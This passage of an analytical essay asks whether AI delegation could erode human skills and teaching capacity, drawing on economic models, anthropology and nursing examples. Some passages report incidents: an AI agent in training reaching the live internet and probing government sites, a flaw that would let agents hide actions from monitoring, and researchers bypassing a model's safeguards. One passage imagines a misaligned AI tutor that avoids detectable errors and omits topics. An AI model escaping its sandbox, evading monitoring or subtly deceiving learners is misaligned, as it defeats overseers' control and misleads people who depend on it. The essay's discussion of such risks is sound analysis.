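*X* is the current accuracy of the community's general knowledge, and *X*′ is its accuracy in the next period. *C* is what everyone's learning adds, and *V* is how much the world changes between periods. If *V* is 0.1 and *X* is 5, the community has to add 5 each period to keep *X* at 5. If AI leads people to add only 3 each period, *X* falls to 4.4 in the next period and eventually settles at about 4.2.

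It may not settle there, however. With less general knowledge, people gain less from learning about their own case, so they learn even less and *X* falls further. Whether this decline ends in total collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%.

The figure of 4 comes from how effort changes when little knowledge is left. If *X* halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because there is less to keep up to date. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose to make falls only to half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little to stop knowledge shrinking towards zero. In that case, sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse inevitable, however much knowledge the community starts with.

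It also means that withdrawing the AI might not restore a community's knowledge. With an elasticity above 4, zero knowledge is a stable state even without AI, and a community recovers only if its knowledge is still above a critical level. Below that level, people in the model have too little to gain from learning. This result is more pessimistic than Park, Kim and Han's, where any positive ε eventually allows recovery once people stop delegating.

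Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity for any real group. An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Effort responds less to the reward where training is compulsory, and they give medicine as an example. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI would erode general knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. A hospital that lost its AI could also pay or require its staff to learn, which nobody in the model can do.

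The model includes no teachers. People in each period inherit the community's general knowledge automatically, without the years of instruction that a real newcomer needs. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why people might stop learning than for predicting how long they would take to start again.

### Older people who keep and teach knowledge

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out the people who would prevent a collapse. Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. Real societies have older people who know a great deal and spend much of their time passing it on. Robbins cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who found that about a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Hawkes argues that their support for children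 and grandchildren helped humans evolve long lives.

Robbins argues that AI would not discourage such people in the way the model describes, because solving their own problems is not why they teach. They would keep adding to general knowledge even if the young stopped. Acemoglu and colleagues have already modeled the effect of a steady addition, in a version where AI produces the new general knowledge without human help. In that version, knowledge cannot collapse to zero and settles at a low but positive level.

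In the example above, suppose the young add nothing and older people add 0.5 each period, a tenth of what the whole community used to add. *X* then settles at 2, compared with 5 before. So a small group can preserve a good deal of knowledge, though the amount here depends on invented numbers.

One reply to Robbins is that older experts were once young learners, and people who never learned a skill because AI did it for them cannot teach it to their grandchildren. If nobody replaces the older experts, their contribution ends when the last of them dies. In the example, *X* then falls from 2 to 1 over the next five periods and keeps falling.

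The reply is sound, but it holds only if almost everyone stops learning. A group that preserves a skill can maintain its numbers if each member trains one successor over a career, a far lower rate than any in the table of teachers. Professional pride, religious duty or enjoyment might motivate a few dozen people to do this, as they do in many old crafts. But a few dozen nurses or electrical engineers would be a very small base from which to retrain a country, and they would have to keep practising their skills as well as remember them.

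Such groups still have time to form. Someone who finished training at 25 in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, will turn 65 in 2062. Until about then, most professions will have some members who learned the work without generative AI, although fewer each year. These members can teach successors only if someone younger wants to learn.

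## Is education a chokepoint for the rest of the economy

After AI fails, most of the people who could teach a trade will be working in that trade, not in schools or colleges. This makes Premise 5, that other sectors cannot rebuild without education, less obvious than it looks.

### Four tests

The table applies four tests to education and to two other sectors that are strong candidates for chokepoints. Three of the tests come from the definition of a chokepoint, and the fourth is whether rebuilding a sector requires some of what people have lost. Machine tools are the lathes, mills and grinders that shape metal parts, including the parts of other machines.

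| Test | Education | Electricity | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sector needs it | Yes. Nearly all work takes skill, and most takes reading and arithmetic, but a sector can go years without new recruits | Yes, and most sectors notice within seconds | Mostly indirectly, when machines wear out and need new parts |
| Nothing replaces it | Doubtful. People also learn from colleagues, relatives, books and practice | Partly. Generators can run a hospital, but not a whole economy | Partly. Hand tools can make simple parts, and a country can import the rest |
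| It is slow to rebuild | Yes. Even with enough teachers, children need years to learn to read and calculate well | Hours or days if the equipment is intact, but years if it isn't | Years for a whole industry, less if some factories survive |
| Rebuilding it takes some of itself | Yes for training teachers, less so for trades whose practitioners can teach | Yes, but a small generator or a neighbouring country's grid is enough | Yes, but people can start with crude tools and improve them |

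The blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power, shows how little electricity a grid needs to restart. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. Operators began with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start unaided, and almost everyone had electricity again by the next morning. Recovery would have taken far longer if the blackout had destroyed large transformers, because utilities may wait two years or more for a new one.

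The problem seems harder for machine tools, since a machine usually needs accurate parts to make accurate parts. In the nineteenth century the engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a way around this for flat surfaces. A worker rubs three metal plates together in pairs and scrapes off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can fit in every pairing only if all are flat. The worker doesn't need a flat surface to start, but does need to know the method and have the skill to scrape metal by hand.

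Both sectors therefore need trained people to restart, while education depends much less on either sector. Some Cambodian classes met under trees in 1979, without electricity or new equipment. This difference is a good reason to take premise 5 seriously. The case for education as a chokepoint is weakest on substitutes, because people can learn a skill in so many ways without it.

### Goods that go into making everything

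The economist Piero Sraffa precisely defined what it means for a product to be needed by every industry. His 1960 book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* begins with a society that "produces just enough to maintain itself" (quoted in Zambelli 2016, *Production of Commodities by means of Commodities and Non-Uniform Rates of Profits*). In his first example, the society makes only wheat and iron, and the wheat it uses includes food for the workers.

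| Industry | Wheat used (quarters) | Iron used (tons) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 280 | 12 | 400 quarters of wheat |
| Iron | 120 | 8 | 20 tons of iron |

The two industries together use 400 quarters of wheat and 20 tons of iron, which is exactly what they produce, so they can do the same again next year. Sraffa called products like these basic, meaning that they enter directly or indirectly into every process of production (Roncaglia 2009, *Basic and Non-Basic Products*). If the society also made jewellery, the jewellery would not be basic, because nobody needs it to grow wheat or smelt iron, and those industries could carry on without any jewellers.

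Suppose the society loses half its iron, and that halving an industry's inputs halves its output. (Sraffa made no assumption about how output changes with scale.) The remaining ten tons of iron would run both industries at half their old size. They would produce 200 quarters of wheat and 10 tons of iron and use all of it, so the society would have no surplus and would never grow back. If each industry produced 20% more from the same inputs, the society could grow by 20% a year and return to its old size in about four years. With no iron, it could make neither product.

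Teaching resembles the iron in Sraffa's example if every industry needs trained workers and every teacher once had a teacher. But under Sraffa's definition, whatever goes into every product must also go into itself, at least indirectly. Any sector that fully passes the test of universal need therefore passes the fourth test, self-dependence, so the fourth test adds less than it seems to. Electricity and machine tools are self-dependent in the same way as education.

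Sraffa's equations also treat labour as given, so they have no industry that produces skilled workers. An economist could add one, but would then have to treat the workers' food, housing and health care in the same way. Nearly everything people need to live and work would become basic, and education would no longer stand out. Whether a product is basic also does not depend on how long an industry could manage without it. Wheat and iron are equally basic, although a wheat shortage would harm people much sooner.

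### Making new skill from existing skill

A model by Robert Lucas, an American economist, deals with speed of recovery more directly. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), adapted it from work by Hirofumi Uzawa, so economists call it the Uzawa–Lucas model. Its central quantity is human capital, *h*, which Lucas defines as a worker's general level of skill. People divide their working time between producing goods, which takes a share *u*, and building up skill, which takes the rest. Skill then grows according to

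dh/dt = δh(1 − u)

Here δ is the maximum rate at which skill can grow, reached when people spend all their time learning. (It is unrelated to the δ in *The enrichment paradox*.) If δ is 10% a year and people spend half their time learning, skill grows by 5% a year. A society with a skill level of 100 gains about 5 in the first year, while one with a level of 1 gains about 0.05 from the same effort. As the skill level *h* approaches zero, so does the yearly gain, and at zero no amount of study adds any skill.

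How much this proves depends on one assumption. Lucas starts with a more general equation, which in simplified form is

dh/dt = c h^ζ (1 − u)

where *c* is a constant. If ζ is 1, this is the first equation again. If ζ is below 1, each further percentage gain in skill takes more effort than the last. Lucas warns that "everything hinges on exactly how this is done" and chooses 1, which allows learning alone to keep an economy growing for ever. But the choice also determines how well a society recovers after losing most of its skill. The table compares it with ζ = ½, with *c* set so that both versions add 5 a year when skill is at its old level of 100.

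| Skill remaining | Years to recover if ζ = 1 | Years to recover if ζ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 12 |
| 10% | 46 | 27 |
| 1% | 92 | 36 |
| 0.01% | 184 | 40 |

The two versions make nearly the same prediction for a society that has lost half its skill, but their predictions differ more than fourfold for one that has lost almost everything. If ζ is 1, a society with exactly zero skill can never recover, while the other equation allows it either to stay at zero or to recover in 40 years. Lucas cites research showing that ζ = 1 is consistent with how individuals' earnings change over their lives. But those individuals lived among plenty of skilled people, so their earnings are weak evidence about a society that has hardly any.

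Lucas also points out that people die, so the equation can describe a family over several generations only if each new member starts at a skill level proportional to what older members have reached. If parents passed on nothing, the family's skill would never rise above what one person can learn in a lifetime. Lucas therefore calls the accumulation of human capital "a social activity", unlike the accumulation of machines.

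The Uzawa–Lucas model therefore supports the idea that producing skilled people takes skilled people, but it doesn't distinguish those who can do the work from those who can teach it. A hospital full of excellent nurses who have never trained anyone would have a high *h*, so its future would look secure in the model. The model also treats one worker as equal to two with half the skill, and an engineer's skill as a sound basis for learning nursing. In Cambodia, by contrast, many adults could read, but the country still needed Vietnamese doctors.

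### Learning at work, at home and from other children

Premise 5 treats education as a sector, but much teaching happens outside it. Hunter-gatherers have passed on difficult skills for thousands of generations without schools. The anthropologist David Lancy concludes that teaching has been largely unnecessary for passing on culture, but by teaching he means dedicated adults giving lessons suited to a child's stage of development. Researchers who count briefer and less formal help as teaching find a lot of it.

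For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (2016), Hewlett and Roulette filmed ten Aka infants in central Africa, aged 12 to 14 months, for an hour each. Adults taught them about 11 times an hour, for instance by showing them how to use a digging stick. Nearly half of these episodes lasted less than three seconds. The infants spent 3.8 minutes of the hour being taught and more than nine minutes practising skills in play. Most of the filming took place while adults were relaxing in camp, so the rate of teaching was probably lower at other times.

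What people teach matters as much as how often they teach. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) observed 59 children aged 3 to 18 in two Ethiopian societies, for two hours each. They classed honey production, hunting and boat-building as complex skills, which have many steps that a child can watch. Medicinal plants and marriage rules counted as opaque knowledge, where a child can't see why something works or what the rule is.

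What children were taught was 15 percentage points more likely to be opaque, and 8 points less likely to be a complex skill, than what they learned in other ways, such as watching or practising. Children of the Nyangatom, who keep livestock and respect a strict age hierarchy, learned more from parents and other adults, while children of the Koygu, who identify as hunters, learned more from other children. Two hours is a short time to observe a child, and some skills fit either category, but the study gives a reason to doubt that the hardest practical skills always need the most teaching.

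A nursing student can learn a good deal about lifting a patient by watching and helping, but can't learn that way why two drugs are dangerous together. If colleges closed, hospitals could probably still teach most of the practical work, but new nurses would depend on books and knowledgeable colleagues for the explanations.

Children in these societies have the advantage of seeing adults at work. *Where innovations flourish*, a review of how hunter-gatherers learn, describes Baka children who help with butchering, where they can overhear adults and prompt them to teach. Trainees in open surgery learned in much the same way while holding tissue aside for the surgeon. If AI does the work, learners have less to watch or help with, at home or in a hospital.

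Teaching happens in so many places that closing one kind of institution cannot remove it. In that sense it is the opposite of a chokepoint. AI could still weaken it in many places at once, by doing junior employees' work in law firms and software companies while also giving lessons in schools. The damage would then come from the use of AI across every sector, whether or not the education sector was at the centre of it.

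### How naturally people teach

A related objection is that teaching comes so easily to people that a society could hardly lose it. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), Csibra and Gergely argue that human communication evolved partly to pass on general knowledge. Someone who is shown how to open one milk carton, for example, learns how to open all cartons of that kind. They propose that infants are born ready for such lessons and recognise signals, such as eye contact, that an adult is addressing them.

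In one experiment, six-month-olds tended to look where an adult looked only if the adult had first made eye contact or used the sing-song voice people use with babies. In another, toddlers watched an adult make a toy mouse hop into a house. They often just put the mouse inside without making it hop. But if the adult had already told them that the mouse lived in the house, they copied the hopping more often, apparently because they took the hopping to be the new information.

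Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants respond to many of these signals but doubts that the responses evolved for teaching. Animals as different as iguanas and chickens also react to a direct gaze. Newly hatched bobwhite quail are more likely to approach a call that has answered their cries. Heyes thinks that such responses probably evolved for social bonding and that people learn to use them for teaching. The infant evidence is also mixed. *Gaze following*, a 2022 review, cites a study in which six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze with or without the signals.

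Natural pedagogy is mainly a theory about learners, but the worry about AI concerns teachers. In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) argue that children learn to teach by taking part in teaching, and that without this experience they would either not learn to teach at all or learn only the simple methods seen in other animals. They point to differences between societies. In experiments in industrialised countries, children were teaching mostly through verbal explanation by the age of five, whereas children in rural Vanuatu relied on short commands and learning by doing until about eight. Adults there who had spent longer at school used a wider range of methods to teach paper folding.

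If they are right, forty years of AI schooling could change how people teach but probably wouldn't remove their ability to do it. The experience they consider essential comes mostly from everyday life, as when a parent points something out or gives a child a small task. Children would still have that experience even if schools delegated every lesson to AI. Detailed explanation is more at risk, since schooling seems to encourage it, although children might also pick it up from an AI tutor that explains things well. No study appears to have tested this.

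Brandl and colleagues list the ability to spot errors, meaning differences between a novice's performance and an expert's, as one part of teaching. This ability can't come from instinct or from general experience of being taught. A parent can spot a child's mistakes in tying a shoelace because the parent can tie one, but someone who has never nursed can't spot a student nurse's mistakes, however good they are at teaching in general.

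### Nurses without teachers, and teachers without nurses

Premise 5 is hard to reconcile with how quickly practitioners can learn to teach. Training Within Industry's course took ten hours, while learning the work itself takes far longer. In nursing, for example, the effect on a hospital would depend on whether it lost its practitioners, its teachers, or both.

| | Teachers survive | No teachers survive |
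|---|---|---|
| **Practitioners survive** | The wards run and training continues | The wards run, and nurses learn to teach as they train novices |
| **No practitioners survive** | Students learn theory, but nobody can demonstrate or judge bedside care | Staff depend on records, experiment and outside help |

A hospital with 300 nurses might lose 30 each year. While it still has both practitioners and teachers, 30 experienced mentors can replace them by each training one novice a year.

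Now suppose that all 300 nurses can do the work but none has ever taught. Patients still get care on the first night. If first-time mentors take 18 months to train a novice, 30 of them will produce only 20 new nurses a year, and the hospital's nursing staff will slowly shrink. But the hospital can raise that to 30 a year by assigning 45 nurses to mentoring. Nurses will then have less time for patients, and the training will probably be worse at first. The hospital can recover without a college of nursing, provided it has recruits who are ready to learn.

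The reverse case, teachers without practitioners, is stranger. A lecturer who once worked on a ward, and still could, counts as a practitioner, so the teachers would have to be people who know only the theory. They could teach anatomy and dose calculation and mark students' answers, but they could not show a student how a patient looks an hour before collapsing, or tell whether the student had noticed in time. Students would have to learn that from real patients, with nobody to catch their mistakes. After three years of good lectures, graduates might learn faster from a practitioner, but the hospital would still have to find one.

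If neither survives, the hospital needs outside help, as Cambodian medicine did. If nobody elsewhere can do the work either, the hospital must rely on records and on experiment, which is poorly suited to nursing.

The invented hospital that lost its AI system is in two of these positions at once. Its nurses could show newcomers how to wash a patient or change a dressing, but it may have neither practitioners nor teachers for the tasks the AI used to do. If it had delegated only the teaching of those tasks, it would still have practitioners who could learn to teach, but delegating the work as well removes them, even if colleges keep all their lecturers.

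Having practitioners but no teachers is also temporary. The 300 nurses can become mentors only while they are still working or willing to come back. If they never start mentoring, the hospital eventually has neither practitioners nor teachers.

### Reading, arithmetic and the training of teachers

A defender of premise 5 can reply that nursing is a misleading example, because practising nurses work outside the education sector. In teacher training, the skill is teaching itself, so a society that lost its teachers would have no practitioners left. The reply extends to literacy and numeracy, because nearly everyone who teaches these skills to beginners is a schoolteacher. Other sectors also rely on recruits already having these skills. A hospital can teach a recruit to chart a patient's temperature within days, but it isn't equipped to spend years teaching her to read.

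The reply is strongest for teacher training, although a society can get some teaching without trained teachers. Practitioners who turn to teaching can learn from their own early failures, much as Whitworth's plates become flat without a flat plate to copy. But they have no one to watch them teach and explain why a lesson went wrong. Losing teacher trainers would therefore lower the quality of teaching everywhere, perhaps for decades, but it wouldn't stop practitioners from starting to teach.

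For literacy and numeracy, the reply is weaker than it seems. Any adult who can read already practises the skill and can start teaching it, as in Cambodia, though fluent readers seldom remember how they learned and may not know why a six-year-old confuses two letters. A society would run out of potential reading teachers only if most adults could no longer read. Good AI tutors would make that less likely, but never-skilling on a national scale could bring it about, if pupils let AI read and write for them throughout their schooling.

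If AI failed next year, nearly all the workers who had to take over its tasks would already know how to read and calculate, so hospitals and power companies could start retraining them without waiting for schools. A shortage of primary teachers would begin to affect employers only when the children then starting school reached working age, more than ten years later. It would slow the economy's recovery only if that recovery took longer than this, or if delegation had lasted so long that many adults lacked these basic skills.

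Premise 5 is false as stated, because a sector that still has practitioners can rebuild without much help from schools or colleges. The reasons support two narrower claims. First, a sector that has lost both its practitioners and its teachers can recover only slowly unless someone outside can teach it. Second, every sector depends in the long run on basic schooling and on enough people who can teach others to teach, so losing these would slow recovery everywhere. The argument's conclusion would hold across the whole economy soon after AI fails only if AI had displaced practitioners in sector after sector, as well as teachers in schools.

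## Could AI do the reteaching

The best objection to the argument is probably that an AI able to teach everyone would be the best tool for relearning ever built. Cambodia in 1979 had to recruit anyone who could read as a teacher, whereas a country with working AI tutors could give every nurse and electrician a private teacher on the first day.

Premise 4 is that AI teachers may be unavailable or untrustworthy when people need to relearn. That matters only if the AI that teaches fails along with the AI that does the work. This clearly happens in only one of the five situations in the table.

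| Situation | AI teaching that remains | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| All AI is gone | None | People, print and perhaps films have to do everything |
| Only the newest systems are gone | Nearly all of it, on older models | Companies retire older models within a few years |
| One industry has to stop using AI | Nearly all of it, outside the workplace | Learners still need supervised practice |
| Only older models on local machines still run | Basic tutoring in some subjects | Hardware wears out, and there is little evidence from learners |
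| AI works, but people don't trust it | As much as before | Beginners can't check what it teaches |

### When no AI is left

Developers of *open-weight* AI models let anyone download the model as a file, so there are copies on a great many private computers. Those copies would all disappear only if the computers were lost or a ban were enforced even in people's homes.

A ban would leave people with films, simulators and searchable libraries. Without computers, they would have only print, old equipment and one another.

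This situation fits the argument best, but it is probably the least likely of the five. A disaster that destroyed most computers would also disrupt electricity, transport and trade, which might delay recovery more than the shortage of teachers would.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals but took effect immediately. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the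 controls began. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

OpenAI's own pause came after an AI agent in a training run reached the live internet on 20 September through a gap in the company's filtering. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser.) Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. In ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company refers to "internal inference", which suggests the pause mainly affected its research rather than its customers.

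More interruptions are likely. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expects to "hit pause" again. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google never released its newest model to the public.

Both withdrawals were short and older models stayed available, so people were never close to being without AI. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. But the June order shows that access can end without warning, and for many more people than a government intended.

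Older models would be good enough for much teaching. The tutor trials in Nigeria, in Sierra Leone and at Harvard found gains with models that newer ones have since surpassed. A restriction on tool use would also have little effect on a tutor that only talks, because it can explain a subject like fractions without a web browser.

But companies don't keep older models running for long. OpenAI generally retires models two generations old, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), and GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), compiled from the companies' own pages, lists 1 December as the date when Google starts sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the two models that taught the pupils in Sierra Leone. If investigators found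 in 2040 that every model since 2035 shared a dangerous flaw, companies might no longer offer any older ones. People could then fall back only on models they had saved themselves.

### One industry without AI

A government can also take AI away from a single group of users. *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* (Sekulich, 2026) mentions a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Trump administration over an order that government agencies stop using the company's tools. That order concerned one supplier, so the agencies may still have had AI from others. A health regulator could go further and ban all AI from hospital wards while schools and colleges kept theirs.

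The hospital's nurses could then study with an AI tutor in a classroom or at home. It could explain how drugs interact, set exercises in calculating doses and play a patient describing symptoms. It could not stand at a bedside and notice that a trainee had missed something, so mentors would still have to supervise practice.

Even so, an AI tutor could greatly speed up the recovery. If each mentor trains one novice a year, as in the arithmetic for bedside nursing, growing from 100 mentors to 10,000 takes about 35 years. If an AI tutor did half of each novice's training, a mentor could train two a year, and the same growth would take about 20 years. Customer-support agents kept part of their gains during AI outages, which is some evidence that skill learned with AI's help can last without it.

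AI reteaching works only if the reason for the ban doesn't also apply to the tutor. If a regulator banned AI from hospital wards because it recommended unsafe doses, a tutor built on the same model could teach those doses to the nurses who are supposed to replace the banned AI.

### Tutors that run offline

People cut off from the AI companies could run an open-weight model on their own computers. *LLMersion* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a free language tutor that works this way. It reads the learner's own documents aloud, discusses them, listens to the learner speak and corrects their writing. The language model takes up 0.8 to 2 gigabytes and the speech and translation software less than 2 more, so everything fits on a $200 laptop. Users' own measurements suggest that such a laptop produces text and speech about as fast as a person reads and listens.

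Guo and colleagues estimate that the electricity costs about one US cent per hour of study. At American prices, one cent buys roughly 60 watt-hours, which a 100-watt solar panel can generate in about an hour of strong sun.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Arapai*, built an offline maths tutor for secondary schools in Uganda, where only 9% of rural people use the internet. It needs 4 gigabytes of memory but no graphics card. Pupils start with a few questions, and those who score below 70% get an explanation and a worked example. The practice problems then become harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after two wrong ones.

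Arapai uses a language model to write explanations and fixed rules to mark answers, because a model this small might mark wrong work as right. The rules are reliable, but they work only where someone has specified the correct answers in advance. Arapai so far covers quadratic equations, one of about 14 units in the syllabus.

More powerful hardware lets AI tutors handle harder subjects. *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for graduate students in applied mathematics, adapted from an open-weight model that fits on one consumer graphics card. The tutor scored 90% on a full final exam when a second program guided its reasoning, compared with 74% when it could only look up course material. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar, 2025) applies the look-up method to biology, using a small model with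 no internet connection. The exam scores measure how well the mathematics tutor knows its subject and don't establish that students would learn from it.

Neither LLMersion nor Arapai has had a trial with learners. Walusimbi and colleagues have shown Arapai at exhibitions and collected informal comments, while Guo and colleagues have designed a feedback survey but not yet used it. They also cite a discouraging precedent from Peru, a randomised trial of the One Laptop per Child programme in 318 schools. The programme increased the number of computers per pupil tenfold, but maths and language scores didn't improve.

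Guo and colleagues blame the laptops' disappointing results on a lack of capable software, which small AI models could now provide. But the children may also have needed an adult to keep them working, as many pupils who ignored Khanmigo seem to have. If so, laptops with better tutoring software might not help much either.

Offline tutoring could last only as long as people could keep the computers working. Batteries and storage drives wear out, and few countries make advanced chips. A country that couldn't import parts would have to take them from broken machines, and it would need people who know how to do that. The model doesn't wear out, since anyone can copy the file to another working computer.

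An old model would also be out of date. A model from 2026 would have no information about hospital equipment installed in 2050. But its training data would include descriptions of how nurses worked before they delegated much to AI, which is what the hospital would need.

### Why a beginner can't check the teacher

Distrust of AI tutors is harder to work around than a missing internet connection. If investigators discovered that a widely used model had been pursuing aims its developers never intended, the tutors built on it would still run, but people would have reason to distrust them. In some trades, those tutors may be the only teachers left.

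Suppose a student nurse asks an AI tutor how to adjust a drug dose for an elderly patient. The tutor clearly explains a method that accounts for weight and age but leaves out kidney function. This is dangerous for some drugs, because weak kidneys let them build up in the body. The tutor then sets ten practice problems and marks them by the same method. The student gets all ten right, and she would spot the mistake only if she already knew that kidney function matters.

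*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for people who supervise AI at work. It argues that stepping in when automation fails takes solid knowledge of the field, which people who learn a task with AI may never develop. It cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and research in which people preferred models that agreed with them more often. Pupils' approval of an AI tutor is therefore not much reassurance.

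Pupils of one AI tutor would all learn the same mistakes, and some would go on to teach them. Human teachers make mistakes too. One of the laser laboratories led others to try to machine electrodes to a precision that nobody could achieve. But a thousand instructors have different misconceptions, and their pupils may discover this when they compare notes.

A misaligned AI tutor could do more harm than a careless one, because it might avoid the errors people are likely to notice. It could also leave out a topic without saying anything false. Students in Cambodia easily recognised the political aims of their Vietnamese-designed courses, but an AI tutor's aims might not show in any single lesson.

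This danger is hypothetical, and no one appears to have caught an AI tutor doing it, but schools shouldn't assume that the supplier would notice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards.

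### Checks that don't need an expert

The student nurse could also find the mistake by checking a printed pharmacology textbook, which would probably include the advice to consider kidney function. She doesn't need to be an expert to see that the book differs from what the tutor taught. Thirty students could each compare one chapter with the tutor's teaching, which might also reveal missing topics. Textbooks are better for checking facts and procedures than judgement.

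She could also ask several AI models from different companies. Suppose three models each get 1% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on the same question for one question in a million. But if a tenth of each model's mistakes come from a source that all three learned from, such as an error repeated across many websites, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand.

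Some evidence suggests that models are not fully independent of one another. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 leading models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses when given open-ended scientific questions. Models with similar ideas don't necessarily share factual errors, but the similarity suggests that the opinions of three models are worth less than three independent opinions.

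Bisht and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up another's tendency by training on number sequences the other produced, even though nobody could have seen the tendency in the numbers. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, so a school would do better to compare models that rival companies built separately.

Results in practice are the most independent check, because a wrong method eventually fails even if it matches the textbooks and the models' output. Like trial and error, this check suits a baker or a programmer better than a nurse. Some lessons also go untested for years. Engineers who had learned a faulty way to restart a power grid might discover the fault only during a blackout.

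An error would escape all these checks only if the textbooks didn't cover the point, rival models made the same error, and it rarely showed in practice. Few ordinary mistakes would meet all three conditions, but a tutor that set out to deceive might find some that did.

Checking lessons also takes far fewer experts than teaching them. Three experienced nurses could review a fixed set of recorded AI lessons for ten thousand students, but they couldn't check every explanation from a tutor that makes up a new one for each student. A society that distrusts AI could therefore still use it to relearn skills, but it would need at least a few people who know each subject without AI.

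### Know-how that nobody wrote down

An honest and accurate AI tutor might still lack some of what an experienced practitioner knows. Bisht and colleagues argue that the scientific literature, from which models learn, leaves out much of what laboratory workers know. Published papers on new battery materials, for example, seldom mention which recipes need undocumented adjustments or which materials several groups tried and abandoned. Training on more papers wouldn't help, because they leave out the same knowledge.

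This argument concerns autonomous research, but it would apply equally to a tutor. An AI that had learned chemistry from journals might teach a student the published recipe and be unable to explain why the student's attempts kept failing.

Bisht and colleagues also cite evidence that better records can fill part of the gap. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on failed attempts to make crystals, which chemists had recorded but never published. The model then chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Because the chemists had already written these failures down, the study does not show that AI can learn what people are unable to write down.

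Recordings of experts are a better test, because they capture things that experts never put into words. The customer-support assistant, for example, learned partly from its company's best agents. In 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a surgical robot had learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of people doing it on pig organs, without needing a written description of how they moved. The robot then did that part on eight new organs without anyone taking over.

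The robot's success shows that a machine can acquire some tacit skill, but performing an operation is not the same as teaching it. For a trainee, watching the robot is much like watching a film of a surgeon. An AI tutor with a camera might eventually do some of what a mentor does by comparing the trainee's movements with those of experts and pointing out the differences. It would still need force sensors to measure how hard the trainee was pressing.

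Such systems can learn only from work that someone recorded while people were still doing it. Customer-support conversations leave a complete record automatically. A night on a hospital ward leaves charts and notes, but usually nothing about why a nurse went back to check on a patient whose readings were normal.

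## Ways to keep human teaching capacity

A few institutions deliberately keep old skills in use, and their experience gives a rough idea of what would be needed to do the same for work that AI takes over.

### Rebuilding the Ise shrine

Since 690, carpenters at Ise in central Japan have torn down and rebuilt the country's most revered Shinto shrine about every 20 years. The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* (2025) reports that the current rebuilding, the 63rd, covers 125 buildings, takes about nine years and costs $390 million. Craftspeople also remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects by the old methods.

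The 20-year interval makes it easier to pass on skills. A carpenter who first works on the shrine at 25 can return at 45 to lead others and at 65 to advise them. If the interval were 40 years, hardly anyone would work on the shrine twice.

It is uncertain whether anyone chose the 20-year cycle for rebuilding Ise Grand Shrine in order to pass on techniques. Ise City Tourism Association's *The Shikinen Sengu, the largest festival of Ise Grand Shrine* says this was the original purpose, but in Nikkei Asia's *A virtuous circle* a shrine spokesman calls two decades the natural lifespan of a thatched roof. Another theory is that the cycle matches how long stored rice keeps.

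War also stopped the rebuilding after 1462, and it did not resume until 1585, according to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*. Nobody alive in 1585 had worked on the previous shrine, though Japan still had plenty of carpenters. Many other shrines gave up regular rebuilding, so Ise's record probably overstates how well such customs last.

Spread over 20 years, $390 million is about $20 million a year. The money also pays for the buildings and 33 festivals and ceremonies, so preserving the skills alone would cost less. Few employers would tear down a working building to train their staff, but they could schedule other work so that each generation does it alongside the one before.

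### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

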